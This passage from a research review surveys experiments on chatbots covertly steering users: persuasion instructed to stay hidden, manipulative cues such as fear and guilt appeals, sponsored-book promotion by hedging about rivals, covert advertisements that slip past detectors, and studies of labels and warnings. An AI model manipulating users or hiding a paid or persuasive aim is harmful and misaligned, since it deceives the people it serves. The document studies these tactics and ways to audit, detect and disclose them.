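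The cards were also slanted, which complicates the interpretation of these results. A participant whose cards promoted the risky fund, for instance, read three arguments for it and three against the safe one. The study therefore measures how much more a chatbot persuades than one-sided text does, and its effects would probably have been larger if the cards had been neutral. The health cards were written as focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbot did poorly on that topic.

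The finance bonus is also weaker evidence of steering than it looks, because people staked it on their own final plan, whichever fund the plan favoured. Someone who had resisted the chatbot could therefore count as a success. The higher figure may partly reflect confidence people gained from talking the decision through.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check every chatbot reply from the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the user's own perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user. The model found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

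Those rates are rough. The judging model was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent of the time on a set of harder cases. Its agreement with experts was low (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though higher than agreement between experts and laypeople (−0.05).

Explicit steering more than tripled the number of replies containing manipulative cues, yet the two versions did about equally well on all four policy outcomes. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict their success, so an evaluation should measure both frequency and success.

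The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is narrower than the study's size suggests. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations. In finance, explicit steering strengthened more people's preferences than non-explicit steering did, and in health it had a stronger effect on both measures of belief, so the instruction to manipulate may have helped in those two domains. The correlations within conversations also don't establish cause. A chatbot may appeal to fear when a user is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it worked.

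Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, but those tests combined the chatbot groups with the participants who read cards. They show that people in different countries change their opinions or spend their bonuses at different rates, but not that the chatbot influences them differently.

None of the listed survey questions asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to influence them. The closest questions asked chatbot users how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that it had given "a balanced and objective perspective" and that its main priority had been helping them make the best decision for themselves. In the policy experiments, the average rating for balance was 3.70 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering. Both averages are on the "agree" side of the scale, although the model was instructed to argue for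 one position.

The ratings suggest that people didn't find the manipulative version much less balanced. But they don't show what share of people noticed the manipulation, so the largest dataset on the subject can't be used to calculate the minimum share who were swayed without noticing. Adding one direct question and a neutral chatbot would make that calculation possible.

### Simulated targets

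Some evaluations replace the human target with another AI model. In the safety report for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) used a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model has a secret codeword and must get another to say it without catching on. GPT-4o won about 30 percent of its 1,600 games, and o1 won about 40 percent of the same number.

The game is inexpensive, quick to repeat and easy to score. In a simulation, a researcher can also run the same customer with and without steering and see both outcomes, which no human experiment allows. But these outcomes come from a language model, and a model's failure to spot a codeword is very weak evidence of whether a person would spot a sales pitch. A codeword also isn't something anyone wants to buy or believe.

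In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), language models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments were persuasive. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also became harder to persuade when the prompt asked them to observe the exchange as a third party instead of playing the person in it, so a simulated person's resistance depends partly on how the experimenter words the prompt.

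The prompts for Google DeepMind's simulated users specify how much they know and whether they tend to accept or challenge advice. In simulated policy conversations, the judging model detected manipulative cues in 64.5 percent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering. Both rates were more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Simulated conversations can therefore misrepresent what the chatbot does as well as how the user responds.

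Simulations are still useful for trying hundreds of instructions and choosing a few to test on people. They also let researchers try instructions that would be too harmful to test on people. The simulations included a baseline that the human experiments lacked. In the simulated control conversations, where the model just helped the user decide, 1.9 percent of replies contained a cue.

### Consent, deception and harm

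An experiment on unnoticed persuasion can't begin by telling participants exactly what they might fail to notice. Werner and colleagues told people that the assistant serves a seller, and Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to be deceived. Either approach may make participants warier than ordinary users. Velez and colleagues mentioned persuasion but not its subject, which seems a good compromise for a long study.

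To test how much disclosure affects whether people notice persuasion, researchers could tell a random half of consenting participants that the chatbot may try to persuade them, tell the rest only that the study withholds some details, and compare how often each group notices.

Debriefing is supposed to undo the effects of deception, and Google DeepMind's participants had to watch a video and pass a quiz about what had been done. A quiz can show that they understood the explanation, but not that their opinions returned to where they started. In the 2026 autocomplete experiments, an immediate debriefing didn't reduce the shift in opinions. Ethics boards should probably ask researchers to measure opinions again after the debriefing, especially on issues people vote on.

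The limits on harm are harder to overcome. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in a human experiment is indefensible, so they invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and participants could lose at most a small bonus. Princeton's ethics board approved an experiment in which the worst outcome was an unsuitable eBook. These limits are reasonable, but they leave researchers with little direct evidence on whether people would notice a chatbot steering them towards a bad loan or away from a doctor.

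Researchers could raise the stakes to some extent without raising the risk by using real money and steering people between two savings accounts that are equally good for them, or between two equally suitable laptops. This would show whether people notice influence more when the decision matters to them, but not whether they notice it when the advice is bad. Bad advice may be easier to notice because the product has flaws they can find.

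## Can covert promotion be detected from the chatbot's text?

Programs can already find most advertisements inserted into an otherwise neutral answer. Auditors can also collect and compare thousands of conversations, which can reveal a consistent slant that isn't evident in any single reply or to a user who sees only one conversation. Neither method can show that anyone paid for the slant.

### What the eBook chatbots wrote

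Salvi and colleagues analysed the 1,207 conversations in which a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books. Two researchers read samples and listed eleven strategies, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less so. Three AI models then checked every book description for each strategy, and a strategy counted as present only if all three found it.

For each strategy, the researchers subtracted its rate in the chatbot's other descriptions from its rate in sponsored ones. If a chatbot added caveats to 10 percent of its sponsored descriptions and 65 percent of the others, for example, the difference would be −55 percentage points.

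| Sponsored descriptions minus the others | Open persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linked the book to the user's own tastes | +65 points | +33 points |
| Added caveats or warnings (hedging) | −55 points | −38 points |
| Described the book flatly | −42 points | −8 points |
| Length | +67 words | +29 words |
| Confident language | +23 percentile points | +10 percentile points |

Under open persuasion, almost all sponsored descriptions contained praise, a rate 96 percentage points higher than in unsponsored ones. Demonstrably false praise, such as an invented award, was only 3 points more common, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to.

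Salvi and colleagues then tested which differences were associated with a sponsored choice. Hedging was the strongest predictor. In their model, other things being equal, a sponsored choice was 20.9 percentage points more likely when the chatbot hedged about every book except the sponsored one than when it hedged about all of them equally. The corresponding figures were 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 11.8 for personalisation. Praise had no significant association with choices.

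The researchers conclude that the chatbots persuaded more by diminishing the alternatives than by enhancing the sponsored book. That may be right, but the evidence on praise is weak because nearly every sponsored book was praised, leaving few others for comparison. The other figures are also associations, because each model chose its strategies as the conversation went on. For example, a shopper with vague tastes might both draw more caveats from the chatbot and be easier to sway. Testing whether hedging itself works would require adding caveats to some replies at random.

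Detecting the slant requires comparing the chatbot's words and caveats about the sponsored book with those about its rivals, because no single sentence reveals it. Salvi and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew which book was sponsored. An outsider who finds that one book got 67 more words than the others can't tell whether it was sponsored or just the best match, since a good bookseller also says more about the book that suits the customer.

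An auditor can't learn from the experiment how uneven an honest chatbot's descriptions would be. In the group whose chatbot only listed the sponsored book first, language differences between sponsored and other books were close to zero, but that chatbot used the catalogue's descriptions. Even if it had written its own, the average difference would have been roughly zero because sponsorship was assigned at random, however much the chatbot favoured some books over others.

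### Programs that find inserted advertisements

Most research on automatic detection concerns a simpler case, in which a model adds a promotional passage to an existing answer. In the pilot study *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023), Zelch, Hagen and Potthast asked GPT-4 and the search assistant You Chat to work brands into short texts. The results were clumsy when the subject had nothing to do with the brand. One text about an election in Turkey ended by praising Samsung devices for keeping people informed. The models did better when the product fitted the subject, as with instant coffee in a cake recipe.

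For *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues built the first large data set of such advertisements, the Webis Generated Native Ads 2024. They submitted 4,868 popular search queries on ten commercial topics, such as banking and holidays, to YouChat and Microsoft Copilot and kept 11,303 answers. They then had GPT-4 insert ads for suitable products into copies of these answers, and kept the 6,041 copies in which only one sentence had changed.

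They trained two small language models to spot the altered sentences. The better one found 97 percent of the advertisements in the test set (its recall), and 98 percent of the answers it flagged contained one (its precision). GPT-4, with no special training, found 77 percent, but more than half of the answers it flagged contained no advertisement.

The small models had learned, in part, to recognise GPT-4's habitual wording. When a product didn't fit naturally, GPT-4 often introduced it with a stock phrase such as "for those who", which appeared 399 times. A detector can score well by recognising such phrases without learning much about promotion in general.

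Three people labelled 50 answers that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged as advertising and 50 advertisements it had missed, without knowing which were which. Unlike ordinary users, they were looking for a sales pitch, and they caught all but three of the missed advertisements. But a majority of them also thought that 26 of the 50 wrongly flagged answers contained advertising, although nobody had inserted any. Schmidt and colleagues explain that search assistants draw on companies' own web pages and sometimes reproduce their style. They regard these flags as correct for an ad blocker, which is reasonable if the user just wants less sales talk, but the flags are false alarms for someone trying to prove that an operator sold a recommendation.

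### When the advertising style changes

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested whether detectors still work on advertisements unlike those in their training data. (RAG systems retrieve documents and write an answer from them.) They trained seven detectors on a 2025 version of the Webis data, which has 44,727 answers, 13,996 of them with advertisements. Language models then rewrote the 1,904 advertisements in the test set in four styles, each either overt or covert and appealing to either emotion or reason. Some rewrites came from the models used to create the training data, or close substitutes, and others from newer models such as GPT-5 mini. The product, query and original answer stayed the same.

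The table shows the share of advertisements each detector found in the original test set and among covert advertisements that appeal to reason, the hardest style for nearly all the detectors.

| Detector | Original advertisements | Covert and rational, older models | Covert and rational, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BERT, word by word | 98.3% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
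| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 46.1% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.2% | 53.9% | 50.8% |

Covert advertisements were significantly harder to detect than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and those from newer models were harder to detect in 17 of 28. The best detector, which labels each word as part of an advertisement or not, was barely affected. The two lightest detectors, which would be the easiest to run on a phone or in a browser, missed about half or more of the covert advertisements. In general, a detector tuned to one style of advertisement can fail on another, and advertisers have a reason to change their style, so detectors would need regular retesting.

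False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where advertisements are likely rarer than in the test, in which nearly a third of the answers contained one. Heineking and colleagues' precision figures imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without advertisements, and the random forest about 230. If only one answer in 100 contained a covert advertisement from a newer model, about four in five of the best detector's alarms would still be right, but fewer than one in ten of the random forest's would be.

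Even the scores near 99 percent are little evidence of how well a detector would do in a case like the bookshop, where a chatbot with instructions to promote a book writes the whole reply itself and the book may belong on the list anyway. In the tests, the model that added covert advertisements had to return the original answer unchanged apart from the insertion, so there was always a separate passage to find. The clean answers came straight from the search assistants, while another model wrote every advertisement, so a detector might have learned to recognise a change of author. To check this, researchers could have the same models insert equally long passages that promote nothing.

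### Rating replies for brand bias

Another approach is to give a chatbot test prompts and have AI models judge the replies. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to bring out six "dark patterns", meaning design practices that manipulate users against their intentions. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models and had three of those models judge the 9,240 replies.

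One of the patterns in DarkBench is brand bias, which means making the chatbot's own maker or its products look better than the competition. A typical prompt is a request for the best available chatbot. A test for this narrow kind of promotion would not reveal that a shop had sold the top place in a list of novels.

The measured rate of brand bias depends heavily on which model is the judge. Across the 14 models tested, it averaged 29 percent with GPT-4o as judge, 19 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 15 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3 70B, the rate was 26 percent with GPT-4o and 7 percent with each of the other two judges. Gemini was also more lenient than the other judges towards brand bias in Gemini models.

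Three human annotators labelled 1,680 of the replies and agreed only moderately with the AI judges on brand bias. Their labels matched 79 to 88 percent of the time, but most replies showed no brand bias, so a judge could agree often just by answering no. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.44 and 0.49 for brand bias and at least 0.90 for harmful content. Judging whether a comparison unfairly favours a brand is evidently harder than judging whether a reply is dangerous. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected 18,576 human judgements of advertisements in chatbot answers, notes that researchers have done little systematic work on how reliable AI judges are in this area.

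Kran and colleagues recorded what models wrote, not why, so their data can't support their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model may favour its maker's products because the developer deliberately trained it to, or because of the internet text it was trained on. The researchers also couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, where a sponsorship deal would most likely appear.

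Newer work studies longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over several turns, criticises existing safety tests for relying mainly on single replies. *AI Watchdog* scripts five of DarkBench's patterns into live chats, but broadens brand bias to cover any favoured product. In its trip-planning task, the chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other plainly in one.

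Two of the researchers, who knew the definitions but not the script, usually recognised brand bias when both descriptions were in view. One recognised it in 11 of 13 such turns and the other in 12. The automatic detector was less reliable. It matched the script 92 percent of the time when the team selected it, but only about 80 percent in the experiment. It missed about one in eight of the scripted turns and flagged about one in four of the neutral ones. Most of those flags were probably mistaken, since each of the two coders found a dark pattern in only 2 percent of the neutral turns they read.

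Participants did far worse than either. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the scripted messages.

### Audits by matched conversations

An auditor who suspects a chatbot of favouring a brand needs to know what it would have recommended without that bias. A single conversation can't show this, partly because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. On average, only 18 percent of the products named in either of two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both. If each answer named five products, they would have only one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for the same phone as different products.

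That much random variation requires large samples. Suppose a chatbot puts a brand first in 30 percent of conversations when the brand is a sponsor and in 20 percent when it isn't. An auditor would need about 290 conversations of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The auditor also has to test the product that consumers use. Researchers often query models through the programming interface companies offer developers, because it is cheaper and easier to control. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and to this interface less than a second apart, the two answers shared on average only 12 percent of the websites they cited, compared with 15 percent for Gemini.

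A warm tone is poor evidence of covert promotion. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 percent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini. A detector trained to look for enthusiasm would flag ChatGPT often, though the difference could just be one of default writing style.

Swapping brand names is a better test. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, observed that AI search engines mentioned popular brands more often than others, but they couldn't tell whether the brand names or the products were the cause. So they had four models rank five real product pages. On one page, they replaced the brand, the product name and other identifying details with invented ones but left the facts unchanged. The page dropped in the rankings. Rewriting the text while keeping the facts and the brand made very little difference.

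Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, got a more extreme result with skincare. They gave three models ten products with the same price, rating and description, but only one had a real brand name and the rest were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Nobody had paid for or instructed the models to favor it, yet an auditor who saw only the recommendations could easily think they were sponsored.

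The preference was also easy to overcome, since an unknown brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher, on average, to win half the time. This suggests a possible way to distinguish a learned preference from an instruction to promote a brand. The learned preference should give way when a rival is visibly better, while the instruction might not. But the models varied too much for this test to be reliable. At the smallest rating advantage, the unknown brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 22 percent with Claude Sonnet, though neither model had a sponsor.

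Auditors can also vary the question. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request for a comparison table removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested. If a chatbot recommends a different product when asked for a table, its original recommendation probably depended on something besides the products' features.

The most direct evidence would come from the chatbot's instructions. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of both these instructions and the model's behaviour. An auditor with access to both could test the bookshop's chatbot with the same scripted customers, with and without the promotional instruction. The instruction's wording would also be evidence of what the shop wanted.

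### What the text leaves out

Suppose the chatbots of three bookshops each give a customer the same reply, which warmly praises the first novel on its list and adds caveats about the rest. One shop sold the top place to a publisher. Another has no sponsors, and its chatbot picked the novel because it suits her best. The third also has no sponsors, but its model learned to favour the novel because the internet is full of praise for it. No detector that reads only the reply can tell these shops apart, because the text is identical and any intent to persuade is the operator's.

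Matched conversations can rule out some explanations for a chatbot's praise of a book. If an auditor swaps two books' titles and the chatbot still praises the same title, the book's contents aren't the reason, but payment or a bias from training could be. If the same underlying model doesn't favour the title without the shop's instructions, something in the shop's set-up is probably responsible, though it could be a clumsy instruction to recommend bestsellers rather than payment.

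A slant can also come from someone other than the chatbot's operator. When Chu and Hou added clinical-sounding claims to an unknown skincare brand's description, the models chose that brand over the established one 73 percent of the time. A manufacturer who writes such claims intends to persuade, but the operator may know nothing about them.

Even an auditor with full access to the model's instructions might miss a paid slant. An operator can decide which products reach the model before it answers, or train the model on text that favours a client. Heineking and colleagues describe proposals in which advertisers bid to change the probabilities from which a model picks each word. The resulting text would contain no separate advertisement to detect, and the model would need no written instruction to promote a product. An auditor would have to examine the bids, the contracts and the training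 records.

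## Do labels and warnings reduce the influence of a chatbot?

Outsiders often can't tell from a chatbot's words whether its operator wants it to favour something, but the operator knows and could tell users. In the experiments so far, telling people that they were talking to an AI barely reduced its influence, while telling them that the AI had instructions to change their minds cut its influence by about half. The evidence on sponsorship labels in chats is too imprecise to show whether they help.

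### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave 1,500 UK adults the same persuasive chatbot in July 2026 and varied only what a notice said about it. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The server received no data on which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to the notice.

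The control group saw no notice. A second group saw an AI-identity label on a card shown for at least ten seconds before the chat. The card had the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and the words "The conversation partner you are about to talk to is an AI chatbot". Banners above and below the chat window also identified the partner as an AI throughout the chat.

The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy the chatbot would argue for, and explained that the chatbot had been told not to mention this goal. It also quoted the instructions and said that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. The banners repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change the user's opinion.

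Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control arm, 13.1 points with the identity label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the control arm (95 percent interval, 4.4 to 9.2).

The identity label's lack of effect is a stronger result than an ordinary non-significant difference, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically zero. The data ruled out both a reduction and an increase of 3.7 points or more. The estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.97 to 2.08. So the label might have prevented two points of the 12.6-point shift, but it is very unlikely to have prevented much more.

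### Why an AI-identity label does so little

Of the people shown the label, 97.8 percent remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that it told them nothing new. In the control group, 98 percent said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. In the same group, 29.5 percent falsely remembered a label, which they may have inferred from what they already knew.

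That can't be the whole explanation, because identity labels also fail when they do tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Only 31 percent of the readers who were told nothing thought an AI had written the message, while 94.6 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

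The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95 percent interval, −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Among older readers, however, the AI-labelled message raised support about 3 points less than the human-labelled one, though this difference was only just significant. The word "expert" in the label may also have made the AI seem more credible, so a plainer label might reduce persuasion a little more.

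Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship, which Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) describe as a common finding in their survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. In one experiment they cite, people judged the same arguments to be less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the human was described as an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a health authority. In a third, people rated an AI adviser as less competent than a human one but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

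Most of these studies measured what people thought of a message or its author, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how the message changed people's opinions. A reader can think less of a machine's argument and still be persuaded by it. One study of legal advice came closer to measuring behaviour. When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on AI advice than on a lawyer's, and labels removed that preference. But the labels also identified the lawyers, so they may have increased people's willingness to act on the lawyers' advice as much as they reduced it for the AI's.

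### What the intent disclosure changed

The intent disclosure made people more aware of the attempt to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with three statements, such as that their conversation partner was trying to influence their opinion. Scores on this persuasion-knowledge scale were 0.71 points, or about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), higher with the intent disclosure than with the identity label alone. The identity label had no significant effect on these scores.

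People who saw the intent disclosure also reported arguing back more in their heads, but they weren't significantly angrier than the control group. Of those who saw it, 15.5 percent openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1 percent of the control group.

The rise in persuasion knowledge is weaker evidence of noticing than it looks. The card told participants who saw it that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, so they could agree with the statements without noticing anything in the conversation. The control arm also averaged about 4.6 on the scale, slightly on the "agree" side. Many participants in that arm evidently realised that the chatbot was arguing a case, perhaps because the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

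If many people noticed the persuasion anyway, disclosing the chatbot's intent must have done more than alert them to it. People who know the aim before the first message can treat every statistic as advocacy, but someone who works it out in the third round has already absorbed some of the chatbot's argument. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may also have put people off.

Some of the reduction may be in what people were willing to report. A participant who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may be reluctant to admit that it did. Wood and Quinn explained some effects of forewarning in a similar way. Measuring opinions again a few weeks later, in a survey that didn't mention the chatbot, would help distinguish real resistance from saving face.

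Only 79.1 percent of the people who saw the intent disclosure remembered it correctly minutes after the chat. If the disclosure had no effect on those who forgot it, the reduction among those who remembered it would be about 8.6 points instead of 6.7. That assumption is doubtful, because a warning can affect people during a conversation even if they forget it afterwards.

### A warning that doesn't name the aim

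Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning can have a sizeable effect without naming the chatbot's aim. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their initial view. Before the chat, some of them read a general warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning gave no details about the upcoming conversation.

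Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the shift in opinions by 48 percent across both experiments (95 percent interval, 37 to 60). In the second experiment, another group read the general warning and also learned which way the AI would argue. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, just short of statistical significance, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.5.

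The gap between those two results is small, but the published test implies a 95 percent interval of roughly three points either way. Naming the direction could therefore have added almost as much protection as the general warning gave.

The 48 percent figure is also less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, which would be about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift in opinion in the control groups. The two methods weight the two experiments differently, and neither is obviously right.

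Some of the 8.4 points may also have been regression to the mean rather than persuasion, because the AI argued against most people's starting positions. A warning can't prevent regression to the mean, so if it did occur, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these percentages indicate.

### Identity, payment, bias and aim

The table arranges the results by what each notice disclosed. It includes the sponsorship label that Salvi and colleagues tested on eBook shoppers and the warning that Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave people using a biased writing assistant.

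| What the notice disclosed | Experiment | Task | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: an AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | Reading about a policy | None found |
| Identity: the user is talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatting about a policy | Practically none (13.1 points, against 12.6 without it) |
| Payment: which books had sponsors, with a warning that the chatbot would promote some | Salvi and colleagues | Choosing a book | Unclear (55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% without it) |
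| Bias: the assistant is biased | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing about an issue | None found |
| Possible aim: someone can prompt an AI to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Chatting about politics | Down by between a quarter and a half |
| Aim, method and concealment | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatting about a policy | Down by half (6.3 points, against 12.6 without it) |

The notices that mention a motive to persuade mostly did better, but the sponsorship label doesn't clearly fit this pattern. It came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, which partly disclosed its aim, yet the reduction of 5.7 points wasn't significant.

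The label may still have worked, because the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1. Adjusting for the ten comparisons that Salvi and colleagues made among their groups widens it to between a reduction of 15.2 points and an increase of 3.8. The study would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group, instead of 400, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 5.7 points. The interval also doesn't account for any differences that arose because the two groups took part three weeks apart.

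The sponsorship label and the intent disclosure can be compared by the share of the persuasion effect each removed. Open promotion had raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over mere placement, and the label removed about 17 percent of that increase, with an interval from a 37 percent reduction to a 3 percent addition. The intent disclosure removed about 54 percent of the shift in opinions, with an interval from 35 to 73 percent. The intervals barely overlap, so the label probably did less than the disclosure, but it may still have had a moderate benefit.

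Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. A slider records even slight doubt, whereas a shopper can distrust the sales pitch considerably and still pick the promoted book. The choice of book also had few consequences, so shoppers had less reason to resist the pitch.

The notices also disclosed different information. The sponsorship label identified the sponsored books but didn't disclose that the chatbot would criticize the others, which may have been the chatbot's most effective tactic. Salvi and colleagues found that the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, although their analysis suggests that the label didn't change the models' sales tactics enough to matter overall. A better test for shopping would use a notice such as "This assistant has instructions to praise one book and find fault with the rest", which none of these experiments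 included.

The sharper conflict is between the general warning from Orchinik and Rand and the warning about the writing assistant. Both told people that an AI might be one-sided without saying which side it would take, but only the first reduced the AI's influence. The wording may explain this, since "prompted to persuade or manipulate" implies that somebody has a motive, while "biased" could describe an innocent flaw. The task may matter more, because people who accept a suggestion in their own essay have made the argument themselves, while people in a chat can still treat the arguments as the AI's. The writing experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from its warning. Swapping the warnings between the tasks would show whether the wording or the task was responsible.

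### Disclosures outside the laboratory

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their intent disclosure had more than one part, so they can't say which part worked. The part about the chatbot being ordered to hide the campaign's aim would be odd in real life, because a campaign that openly announced its aim would have no reason to give that order. Without the order, the campaign might look more honest and lose less of its influence. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that the mere possibility of a motive accounts for much of the lost influence, but only an experiment that varied each part separately could settle this.

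Participants also saw the notice once, just before a chat on the subject it mentioned. People who use a chatbot every day would soon stop reading such a notice. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which security warnings became less effective with repetition, though the decline was slower when their appearance varied. In everyday use, the notice would often also come further ahead of the persuasion. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its case, so a notice at sign-up could have come weeks before it did.

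An intent disclosure also depends on the operator's honesty. A bookshop could announce that its chatbot "highlights titles we love" and leave out the publisher's payment. It would have a motive to do so, because participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest campaign therefore loses half of its persuasive effect and some goodwill, which a dishonest one would keep until someone caught it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be binding and auditable.

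A chatbot that learned in training to favour famous brands is harder to label, because its operator has no aim to disclose. The operator could truthfully say that it gave the chatbot no promotional instructions, and users might take that as a promise of neutral advice. A general warning would cover this chatbot, but also every chatbot that isn't slanted.

### Training users and warning them during the chat

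Some protections don't depend on disclosure by the chatbot's operator. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, participants without any help made the choice the AI was pushing 71.7 percent of the time. The rate was 53.7 percent when a separate program warned participants during the chat. Requiring people to type a response to each warning brought no clear gain (63.0 percent), and briefing them about manipulative patterns beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance. With 150 people in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the briefing.

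The warnings changed what people chose, but people didn't flag manipulative messages more often or report significantly more awareness afterwards. A warning may make someone cautious about one decision without convincing her that the AI is manipulating her. Or participants may have noticed the manipulation but not bothered to flag it. Either way, an evaluator who measured only noticing would have concluded that these warnings were useless.

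In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model privately advise users while they talked to an AI with a hidden goal. Among 120 people, the advice cut that AI's success rate from 65.4 to 30.4 percent.

Some evidence also supports training users in advance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) had 274 people either play the part of a language model going through its training or watch a video on the history of AI. The participants then met an AI that asked for a charity donation, solicited money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. Compared with the video, the role-play lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half of the video group had given in, about 37 percent of the role-play group would have. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045). The persuasion also followed soon after the lesson, so it isn't known whether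 the benefit lasts.

### The cost to honest advice

In the role-play experiment, trained participants were also somewhat less likely to donate to the charity, a request that most people would consider legitimate. Warnings can likewise reduce the influence of accurate arguments. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the intent disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, even though AI models rated 95.7 percent of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate.

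Some of that reduction is reasonable. The chatbot gave only one side, and a selection of true facts can mislead, so a careful reader should discount what it said. But a health service's chatbot that openly tries to persuade people to get vaccinated might also lose half of its effect, which could do real harm.

To find out whether a notice makes people more discerning or just more stubborn, researchers would also have to show it to some users of a balanced chatbot, which neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand did. Orchinik and Rand did find that their warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI (a drop of 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from −2.4 to 0.7). This is some evidence that the warnings don't make people cynical about AI in general, but people who trust AI as much as before could still dismiss a good argument from it.

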